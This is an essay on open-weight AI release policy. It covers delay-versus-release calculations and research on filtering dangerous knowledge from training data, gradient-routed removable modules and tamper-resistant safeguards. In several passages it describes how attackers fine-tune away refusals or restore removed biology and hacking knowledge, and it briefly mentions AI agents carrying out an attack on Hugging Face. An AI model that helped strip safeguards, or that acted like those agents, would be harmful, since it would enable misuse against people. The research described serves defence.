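Supporters of openness, like their opponents, fear a catastrophe, so the dispute isn't simply about benefits and harms. The July open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". In an October 2026 lecture, Lambert listed four reasons people want open models: commercial interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom. The third is a fear that existing social structures won't survive if a few groups control powerful AI.

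Amodei also fears lasting domination, but by an authoritarian government with superior AI. This is the first of two "nightmare scenarios" in Anthropic's July statement. People on both sides worry that somebody will gain power that nobody can take back, but they disagree about who is most likely to gain it.

Irreversibility is a concern with closed release as well as open release. A company or government that used superior AI to entrench itself might be as hard to remove from power as published weights are to withdraw. Still, a single release is harder to undo than a single decision to withhold a model, because the developer can publish the weights later. The fear of concentrated power is a more convincing objection to a general policy of closure lasting years than to holding back one model for six months.

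People also disagree about how powerful AI will become. Ethan Mollick, whom Zvi quotes, thinks most people who discuss open weights don't share the labs' belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and so don't expect grave biological risks. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon goes further, saying nobody can consistently expect AGI and favour open source. Zvi thinks this is overstated, since someone could support open release up to a certain level of ability. Expecting powerful AI can also be a reason to support open release, because the more powerful someone expects AI to become, the more reason she has to fear a few people controlling it.

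### Release now or wait

A simple calculation helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose an open model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month for 12 months, after which something better replaces it. With probability q, it proves dangerous and causes 100 units of harm. On average, releasing it now is worth

12 − 100q.

The developer could instead keep the model for six months and find out whether it is dangerous. If it is safe, the developer publishes it and people get the remaining 6 units of benefit. If it is dangerous, the developer never publishes it, and nobody gains or loses anything. Waiting is therefore worth

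6(1 − q).

Waiting is worth more than releasing now when q is above 6/94, or about 6.4 percent. If q is 3 percent, releasing now is worth 9 units and waiting is worth 5.8. If q is 10 percent, releasing now is worth 2 units and waiting is worth 5.4.

Whether waiting is better depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the harm is 1,000 units instead of 100, waiting is better once q, the chance that the model is dangerous, exceeds 0.6 percent. If the harm is only 20 units, q has to exceed 43 percent. Two people who both think a model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous can therefore reach opposite conclusions, because one is imagining more break-ins and the other a pandemic.

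### Option value

At 10 percent, releasing the model now does more good than harm on average, but waiting is better. Economists explain this with option value, the value of being able to decide later with more information. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions about whether to build on wild land.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a farmer who can clear a forest today or wait to learn how valuable it is. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, perhaps because of its genetic information, waiting and preserving it is worth 320, while waiting and then clearing it is worth 140. If it turns out to be less valuable, preserving it is worth only 60, so the farmer should clear it. A farmer who clears the forest today can't make this choice later.

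*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a short proof that the value of learning the facts before deciding is never negative. Someone who learns the facts first can pick the better action in each case, so on average they can't do worse than someone who has to pick one action for every case in advance. The proof doesn't assume that anyone dislikes risk, so a developer who doesn't can still have a reason to wait.

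But people lose 6 units of benefit if the developer waits six months. When q is 3 percent, a developer who learns nothing in that time should still publish, which is worth 3 units. A developer who learns whether the model is dangerous gets 5.8 units, so the information is worth 2.8. That is less than the 6 units lost, so the developer should publish now.

The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. If the developer's tests miss half of all dangerous models, waiting is never the best choice in this example. The developer should publish immediately if q is below 12 percent and never publish if it is above that. This may be one reason people who distrust safety tests end up at opposite extremes.

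Option value can also matter less than the ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but made much less difference than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### If a rival releases an equal model

The developer may not be the only one with such a model. Suppose a rival will publish an equal one after three months whatever the developer does. If the developer waits, people lose three months of benefit and get the other nine from the rival's model. The harm arrives too, except for a share r that defenders avert by using the three months to prepare. Waiting is then worth

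9 − 100q(1 − r).

This is more than 12 − 100q only if 100qr is greater than 3. Defenders therefore have to avert more than 30 percent of the harm if q is 10 percent, and more than 60 percent if q is 5 percent. If q is below 3 percent, waiting is the worse choice even if they avert all of it.

The reason for waiting has also changed. In the first version, the developer waits to learn whether to publish. In the second, the model reaches the public even if the developer learns it is dangerous, so waiting helps only if defenders use the time.

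OpenAI expects something like the second version for hacking. It writes that AI with advanced cyber abilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide. Brockman's advice to companies is in effect an attempt to raise r.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for the chance that a head start for selected defenders works. The defenders must have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take about five months on average and well-equipped attackers about a year, a three-month head start works about 42 percent of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, even a full year's head start works only 11 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real speeds.

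*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the benefit to defenders depends on a head start. In its model of a contest over software flaws, defenders do better when they have a more capable AI model than the attackers, but not when both sides get the same one.

Each number in the two calculations corresponds to a factual dispute:

| Number | What it stands for | What people disagree about |
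|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the model is dangerous | How much it adds to what attackers can already do |
| 100 | Size of the harm | Whether the worst case is more hacking or a pandemic |
| 1 a month | Benefit lost by waiting | How well closed or older open models would serve the same people |
| Six months | Time needed to find out | Whether tests can reveal the danger before release |
| Three months | Time until a rival's release | How far behind other developers are, and whether they will publish |
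| r | Share of harm averted | How fast defenders can fix their systems |

### What the calculation leaves out

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the future would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. This is only partly true of AI. A developer can learn a lot from private tests, but outsiders find some problems only after they have the weights. Publishing may be the best way to learn about a model that is unlikely to do much damage, but if a model is very dangerous, the information comes too late to be useful.

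Safety knowledge can lose value as models advance. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers such cases, though it is about pausing AI development rather than release. Researchers may also learn faster with stronger models, so the best time to pause isn't always the earliest.

The calculation also leaves out concentrated power. If a six-month delay made lasting domination slightly more likely, adding an average harm of 3 units, waiting would be better only if q exceeded about 9.6 percent. Nobody knows how large this harm is, and for a single model it may be close to zero.

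Releasing a model early could also change when a rival releases its own. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 before another company did. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to get funding. An early release could therefore delay a rival's model, but it could also speed one up by giving the rival better weights to build on.

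Finally, Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar ability. A spy agency might steal the weights or distil the model, while a small hospital can do neither, so withholding it could delay defenders more than the most capable attackers. It would still stop many casual attackers.

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages aren't the chances that each policy is right. When Commey changed the ranges of the assumptions, the share of cases in which controlled access came out best varied from 7.7 to 32.3 percent.

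### Who has to prove their case

Nobody knows q for a real model, and NTIA advises "epistemic humility" about some of the future risks and benefits. So much depends on what developers are allowed to do while this uncertainty lasts.

The signatories of the open letter want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That could mean harms demonstrated in a test, which would put them close to Amodei's position. It could also mean that somebody has to get hurt first. Society could probably survive waiting for that with hacking, but in biology the first demonstrated harm might be catastrophic.

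David Sacks opposes a regulator because he expects long queues of models waiting for approval and says China wouldn't adopt the same constraints. According to Fortune (2026), he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in America. Both are real reasons to avoid delay, but neither is evidence that a particular model is safe.

MIRI's rule, which puts the burden on the developer, would block many harmless models if a government applied it strictly. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

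It seems more reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on how much harm a model could cause. In the first calculation, someone who wants to delay a model that could cause 20 units of harm would have to show that it is quite likely to be dangerous. If it could cause 1,000 units, the developer would have to show that danger is very unlikely. This wouldn't end the dispute, because people would still disagree about the worst case. But it would spare a small crop-disease model the scrutiny that a model with expert knowledge of viruses should get.

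Zvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government finds, and deal with catastrophic risks. This is true, but it doesn't establish where the limit should be.

### Who gains and who gets hurt

The developer, the hosting companies and the users gain from an open release, but an attack may hurt people who have never used the model. The calculation adds up these gains and losses as if the same people received both.

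Commey assumes that a developer counts its own profit but only a share of the harm. Suppose the developer in the first calculation receives all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Releasing now is then worth 12 − 10q to the developer, which is always more than waiting, so it would publish even a model it knew to be dangerous.

Real developers of open models also usually receive only a small part of the benefit, because they give the model away. A developer that received a tenth of the benefit and bore a tenth of the harm would still make the choice that is best for society. Commey thinks companies may release too much when openness helps them set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product and others bear the harm from misuse.

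Closed developers have the opposite incentive and may restrict a model more than they should. They keep their subscription revenue whether or not withholding the weights protects anyone, and they don't bear the losses from attacks that defenders could have prevented with access to the weights.

Some people have the most at stake under either policy. A small hospital benefits from a cheap model that keeps patient records on its own machines, but is also an easy target for a criminal with the same model. Someone in a country with little access to closed models would miss out on much of AI's value if developers stopped releasing open ones, but a pandemic would reach her too. MIRI is right that the public hasn't agreed to the risks of open release, but people outside the United States also haven't agreed to let American companies and officials decide which models they can use.

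Even if both sides agree on the numbers, some people will still object on moral grounds to weighing all the benefits and harms on one scale. They include people who think no amount of money saved can justify a risk of mass death, and people who want open models for the sake of freedom. Lambert sums up the fourth motive on his list with the question "Why should anyone get to control the world's most powerful technologies?", which an estimate of benefits and harms doesn't answer.

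### The record of past warnings

Supporters of openness can reasonably ask why they should believe the next warning about open models, given how earlier ones turned out. OpenAI published GPT-2's largest version 264 days after announcing it in 2019, according to Commey. In Interconnects, Lambert writes that the fears about open models that followed GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went". Many people expected a wave of machine-written disinformation, but he says other bottlenecks turned out to matter more.

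People who want tighter control, including Zvi, say the warnings were early rather than wrong. Zvi quotes Dean Ball, who compares the current dispute to the one over SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill. Ball says the rhetoric is the same, but that many of the risks that motivated the bill are now "manifestly happening in the real world".

How strongly the record counts against people who warned of disaster depends on how likely they thought it was. Suppose someone had given each of three models a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. All three would have turned out fine about 73 percent of the time, so three quiet releases would be weak evidence against that person's judgement. If the estimate had been 90 percent for each model, the chance of three quiet releases would have been only one in a thousand. The record therefore counts heavily against people who were sure of disaster,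 but not against those who thought it unlikely and still wanted a delay. It is also weak evidence about abilities that the earlier models didn't have.

Some of the feared harms have occurred. Lambert says open image models are well past the first red line because people use them to make sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. He considers hacking a more serious concern than the earlier ones because weaknesses in digital infrastructure are already visible.

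Reassuring predictions have failed too. In April 2026 Lambert called it "a total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed lab's abilities. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on some attack tests in less than five months. Even Zvi, a pessimist, overestimated the time left when he wrote, soon after the July letter, that he expected open models to reach the level of Mythos within a year.

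Brockman's August warning about GLM-5.3 is unusually easy to check because it concerned a particular model due that month. The rise in AI-aided attacks that autumn fits the warning, but nobody has established how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The warning therefore looks better supported than those about GPT-2, but it isn't fully confirmed.

People on both sides sometimes overstate what the attack on Hugging Face shows about openness. An economist quoted by Zvi said it went almost exactly as people worried about AI had predicted. But OpenAI's agents carried it out with closed models, so it supports warnings about capable AI in general, not about publishing weights.

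### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone prominent in the dispute has something to gain. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that the companies opposing a ban are acting only on principle. Nvidia's largest customers are trying to depend less on its chips, and open models could bring it new customers. Replit, which builds services on other companies' models, wants lower prices. OpenAI may worry that officials will decide which models it can offer.

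Some supporters are also selective about openness. Critics quoted by Zvi joked that they were looking forward to Nvidia publishing the code for CUDA, its software for programming its chips, and Microsoft the code for Windows.

Anthropic has at least as much at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that the company reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Good free models could lower the value of those shares. But Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they also earn money from closed models. A company's business model evidently doesn't determine its public position, although signing required little of them.

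Warnings can also be good marketing. Brockman tells companies to fix their security quickly and recommends several OpenAI products to help. He adds that competitors sell suitable tools too, and the advice could be sound even if it brings OpenAI customers.

Universities and platforms also have interests. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He also writes that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million after the attack, and that the money looked to him like a gift to Hugging Face's own platform.

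Discounting claims by how hard they are to check makes more sense than ignoring everyone with a financial interest, which would exclude most of the expertise on the subject. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 need only a modest discount, because anyone with the hardware can download the same model and repeat them. An AI company's private estimate of future danger needs a larger discount, and so does a chipmaker's assurance that openness will help defenders.

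Statements and actions that go against a party's own interest deserve extra weight. Z.ai had good commercial reasons to publish GLM-5.3 immediately, so its decision to delay releasing the weights for two weeks is better evidence of danger than a competitor's warning. Amodei's view that a ban on Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers is more persuasive because such a ban would have helped Anthropic.

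## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers would find it much easier to decide about open release if they could first take the dangerous knowledge out of a model. If a model had never learned how to make a virus more contagious, people who removed its refusals would still get little help from it in doing so.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting the dangerous text before training. They can also let the model learn from that text in a separate part of the network, then remove that part.

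### How data filtering works

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a collection of text. Data filtering removes dangerous documents from that collection before training starts. The collection may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and running a large AI model on all of them would be expensive.

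O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, designed a cheaper filter for knowledge related to biological weapons:

1. A language model picks out key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents about risky biology.
2. A simple program searches the whole collection for those terms. It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is more than 90 percent of the total.
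3. A classifier (here a small model trained partly on examples that experts had labelled) reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be dangerous. The filter deletes those that score above a threshold.
4. The developer trains the model from scratch on the rest.

The classifier added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. O'Brien and colleagues used it only on the last, more specialised part of the data, and for some models they didn't use it at all. Where they didn't use it, they deleted every document that the keyword search found, about 8 percent of the main collection, because they would rather lose harmless text than let dangerous text through.

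### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

Always picking the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 percent on the original questions, so the team removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a separate version, they measured the probability a model assigned to each answer without showing it the alternatives. Filtered models did about as well as random guessing on that version, and no worse than the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

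The team then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one round of changes to the weights) on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this retraining, whereas attackers can usually undo defences added after training within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia text broke one of the best of those defences, but it taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats.

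Filtering did much less to stop a model from using dangerous text it was given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read each paper's abstract first. Combining filtering with a defence added after training prevented this, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

The team also added false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting it to make the real facts harder to learn. This helped very little and often raised the models' scores on the real questions, perhaps because any text about biology made them better at guessing.

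Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude without precise knowledge but can't work out the details of a laboratory procedure it has never read about.

### What followed

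Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in the training data without its dangerous sentences. They tested the method on medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In medicine, their largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Token filtering worked better as models grew, and it harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did.

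Filtering doesn't always work, though. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They think the details of the filter may matter a lot. But companies rarely publish how much text they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

Some developers have not yet tried to leave weapons-related knowledge out of their models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

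### Gradient routing

A filter has to catch nearly all of the dangerous text to work, and even if it does, the model can't help anyone with the subject, including people the developer trusts. Gradient routing was an attempt to deal with the first problem, and later versions also address the second.

In an ordinary training step, the model predicts the next word, and the computer calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. These adjustments are called the gradient. Gradient routing cancels some of these adjustments, depending on the text. For example, a developer can let articles about viruses change only one small group of weights, then delete that group after training.

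Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) found in *Gradient Routing* that the method could also capture related text that nobody had labelled. In one experiment they routed only the word "California" to a particular place in the network, but related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" ended up there too. They call this absorption. Once some weights specialise in a subject, they contribute much of what is needed to predict other text about it, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

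They also tried it on virology, using a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words, including "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the weights that had learned from them. This damaged the whole model, so they repaired it with a little ordinary training. Even after they retrained it on two documents about risky biology, its error on that subject was 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 higher on ordinary web text. The result was almost the same when they excluded the 20 words from the measurement, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

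### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method so that it did less damage to the rest of the model. Before training, the developer sets aside a few weights for the unwanted subject. Text that the classifier confidently labels as dangerous can change only those weights. The developer switches them off for some of the harmless text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text with an uncertain label can change any of the model's weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

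Absorption is especially useful for the uncertain text. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories, while leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 tokens of it, which is 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

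They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using their method to remove knowledge of biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For any given level of other knowledge, their method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter, but it needed about 5 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

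An attacker needed 350 retraining steps to restore the biology knowledge, the same number as with the stricter filter. Fifty steps were enough against a leading method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

### GRAM: modules that a developer can delete

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Most of them work at AE Studio, a company that did the research with Anthropic. For each sensitive subject, their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer of the network. The main experiment covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The researchers used the programming language Lisp as a harmless stand-in for specialised code.

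A training step on a virology paper goes like this:

1. The computer switches on the general part of the model and the virology module. The other three modules stay off.
2. The model uses both active parts to predict each next word in the paper.
3. The computer compares the predictions with the real text and works out how to adjust the weights.
4. It always adjusts the virology module. In the main experiment, it adjusted the general part only half of the time.

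Training the general part on virology papers more often makes the complete model better at virology, but deleting the module then removes less of that ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version in which the general part never learns from such text.

Every training step on ordinary text updates the general part of the model. About one in five of these steps also switch on and update a randomly chosen module, so that the general part works well with or without the modules.

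After training, the developer can keep or delete each module, so four modules give 16 combinations from one training run. Filtering would need 16 separate runs. Roland and colleagues compared only five of the combinations with filtered models: the one with no modules and the four with a single module. With all four modules switched on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone.

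For an open release, the developer has to delete a module from the file rather than just switch it off, because anyone who downloads the weights could switch it back on. A developer that wants only a public version could filter its training data instead. GRAM is more useful if the developer also wants a complete version for people it trusts, or can't label its training data well.

### How GRAM compared with filtering

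Roland and colleagues scored a model's ability in a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it was equally good at that subject. A score of 1 means the model is as good as the finished ordinary model, and 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary model was 60 percent of the way through training. A model without virology still scores above zero, because knowing English and general science helps it predict virology papers.

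In an early test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and filtering scored 0.96. When a model kept stories about aliens, it scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering on stories about deadlines, one of the removed topics.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens for each sensitive subject. GRAM again did about as well as filtering when every document had a label. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, so GRAM removed much more of the knowledge. This matters because real collections of text are badly labelled. But the missing labels were random, and a real classifier may miss the documents that are hardest to recognise, such as one that describes a dangerous method in unusual words.

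In a simpler method that worked nearly as well as GRAM, the developer trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small removable adapter for each sensitive subject. This method matched GRAM when the labels were complete, but did worse when half were missing or when someone combined several adapters.

The team repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones. A very large model without its virology module could therefore be better at virology than a small model that kept it.

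### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

The four studies tested this in very different ways:

| | Largest model | What they removed | Text used for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues | 0.7 billion parameters | Virology | Two documents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology on Wikipedia | 92 million tokens, which restored it fully |
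| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Four subjects | About 0.5 million tokens |

Knowledge removed with GRAM's modules was about as hard to recover as filtered knowledge, but the attacker in that test had only about 1/600 as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge, as with filtering.

Even the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 training steps can almost certainly run thousands more for very little money. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text. WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000, and text that taught someone to make a weapon would need rarer expertise than that fairly harmless material.

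This could stop a lone amateur, unless somebody else had already uploaded a retrained version, but probably not a government, which can hire biologists.

### Other limits

Nobody has shown that these methods work at the size of the most capable open models. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest GRAM model. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The GRAM tests measured how well models predict text, which is only indirect evidence of what they can help someone do. The experiments also stopped before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and that training might undo some of the separation.

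Dangerous knowledge can also come from ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of what a person needs to build a biological weapon. A model might work out the rest from textbooks, and more capable models should be better at this. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter.

Search tools are a more immediate problem, because most useful AI agents can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues answer that if the dangerous text is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is fair for simple facts, but it is less convincing for a difficult paper, which a capable model could explain to a novice who could find it but not understand it.

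On the forum LessWrong, someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One answer under Roland and colleagues' post said that a closed developer could watch for users who feed the model large amounts of virology. Nobody can do that for a model on someone else's computer. The same answer argued that having a model read millions of tokens of virology for each task costs more than building the knowledge in. This extra cost applies to open models too, but it only slows an attacker down.

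Filtering also gives legitimate specialists a worse tool, for the same reason it gives attackers one. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses could, like an attacker, give a filtered model the papers it needs. It could also retrain the model, though Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added later may not work as well as knowledge from pretraining.

Filtering can also weaken a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues report that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is strict enough to catch 98 percent of dangerous documents, only 44 percent of the documents it flags are dangerous, and the model loses the harmless ones too. In their own experiment, removing only the biology articles from Wikipedia also made a model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

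How much other knowledge a model loses when one subject is removed depends partly on how it stores what it knows. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes models trained with selective gradient masking for anywhere from none to all of their training, which varied how mixed up biology was with other subjects. Removing biology did more damage to other knowledge when the two were more mixed up. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this damage by separating subjects during training, at least where the subjects are distinct.

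Filtering a new model also does nothing about the unfiltered models that people can already download. It can keep newer, more capable models from making biological attacks easier, but only if most developers near the frontier do it. *Deep Ignorance*'s filter takes little compute, so it is more plausible that most of them would adopt it than that all of them would keep their weights private.

### Cybersecurity

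Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3 suggests that hacking ability is much harder to leave out. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and so had no new pretraining text, but it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, it solved 105 of 869 tasks with a two-hour limit, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai says the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

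GLM-5.3 improved through reinforcement learning, which a filter on pretraining text wouldn't affect. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai used AI agents to build many of the practice environments because its developers couldn't make enough.

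Z.ai deliberately included tasks in GLM-5.3's training that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and Anthropic accuses the company of also training it on closed models' answers to improve its hacking. GLM-5.3 therefore doesn't quite show that hacking ability simply grows out of coding. To find out how much ordinary coding practice contributed, someone would have to repeat the training without those tasks or any such answers.

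The case does show that training a model to find flaws, which defenders want, can also make it much better at exploiting them. A developer that trained a model only for defence could therefore end up with one that is also good at attacking. Leaving out everything that teaches a model to find flaws would probably make it worse at fixing them.

GRAM's results don't settle whether deleting its cybersecurity module removes the model's ability to attack software. The module learned from cybersecurity research papers, while the general part of the model learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the papers. But a model that predicts those papers badly can still be able to read a program, notice that it doesn't check the length of its input, and work out how to crash it. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate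 abilities that overlap this much.

### Why biology is easier to separate

A model that lacks a fact about software can often discover it by experiment. It can run the program, see the result within seconds and try again. This kind of feedback also makes reinforcement learning work well for hacking, since a program can automatically check whether an attack succeeded.

Filtering training data is a much more promising safeguard for biology than for hacking. To find out which mutations help a flu virus spread through the air between mammals, somebody has to do the experiment in a laboratory, and the results appear in a fairly small number of papers. A model that wasn't trained on those papers can't easily make up for them by practising on a computer, as it can with hacking.

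Removing dangerous knowledge still means removing some harmless knowledge too. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that removing a whole field of science gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. To keep a model from reconstructing the dangerous parts of virology, a developer would probably have to remove a lot of the harmless parts as well. Vaccine researchers would notice the loss, though most users would not.

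In cybersecurity, the loss would affect far more people, including defenders like Hugging Face. Even if a developer managed to publish a good coding model with no hacking ability, someone with enough computing power could teach it to hack without any dangerous documents, by setting it practice tasks and rewarding it for breaking in.

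## Making safeguards hard to remove

Leaving a subject out of a model's training denies it to honest users as well as attackers. A developer can instead let the model learn the subject and then try to make its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The safeguard may be a trained refusal or unlearning, which is further training that makes the model worse at the subject. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it still works after someone with the weights has tried to remove it.

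### What the developer is trying to achieve

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make removal burdensome. Removing the safeguard should take more computing, data and skill than misusing the model is worth to an attacker, but a hospital should be able to fine-tune the same model to summarise its records as easily as it could without the safeguard.

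Preventing harmful fine-tuning conflicts with allowing useful fine-tuning because an attacker and a hospital use the same method with different examples. The developer has to make the model hard to train for harmful tasks but easy to train for others, which is especially difficult when the tasks are closely related, as with attacking and defending software. Overwriting the whole model with random noise would make it perfectly tamper-resistant but useless.

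Even a strong safeguard barely hinders an attacker who can download an equally capable model and remove its refusals in minutes.

### Self-destructing models

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) aimed to make a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They described two ways to make adaptation harder, but tested only the first. The first, for attackers with few examples of the task, is to make the model learn less from each example. The second, for attackers with plenty of examples, is to make training take longer.

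Their experiment used a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to stay good at predicting each person's profession but be hard to adapt to predicting gender. They replaced every pronoun with "they" because gender would otherwise have been too easy to predict. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to predict gender, then adjusted the original weights to make that fine-tuning less effective.

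Afterwards, a test attacker tried 50 combinations of training settings and did about as well as if the model had started with random weights, so the original training gave the attacker no head start. An older method, which removed information about gender without simulating a later attack, made no difference. Simulating only 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to protect the model against attackers who used up to 1,000.

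This was a toy problem, and Henderson and colleagues warned against overconfidence in the method. They also pointed out that a developer has to choose the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. Collecting examples for biological weapons would itself be dangerous.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They called their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They first gave the model an ordinary safeguard, then trained it at two levels. The inner level plays the attacker and the outer level plays the developer:

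1. The computer starts from the current weights and runs a simulated attack of 64 fine-tuning steps.
2. It measures how well the safeguard has held up in the attacked version.
3. It goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same kind of attack would achieve less.
4. In the same adjustment, it keeps the model close to its old self on harmless text.

For dangerous knowledge, they repeated this cycle 750 times. The training looks for weights θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

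a · E[D(attack(θ))] + b · R(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and D is low if the safeguard still works with those weights. E is the average over different attacks. R is low if the model has kept its harmless abilities, and a and b determine how much each part counts. For biology, a was four times as large as b.

The choice of D mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to spoil the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Keeping the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next word in a dangerous text worked better.

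They then ran up to 26 attacks on the model, most of them lasting 500 steps, and tested it on WMDP, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues later adapted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

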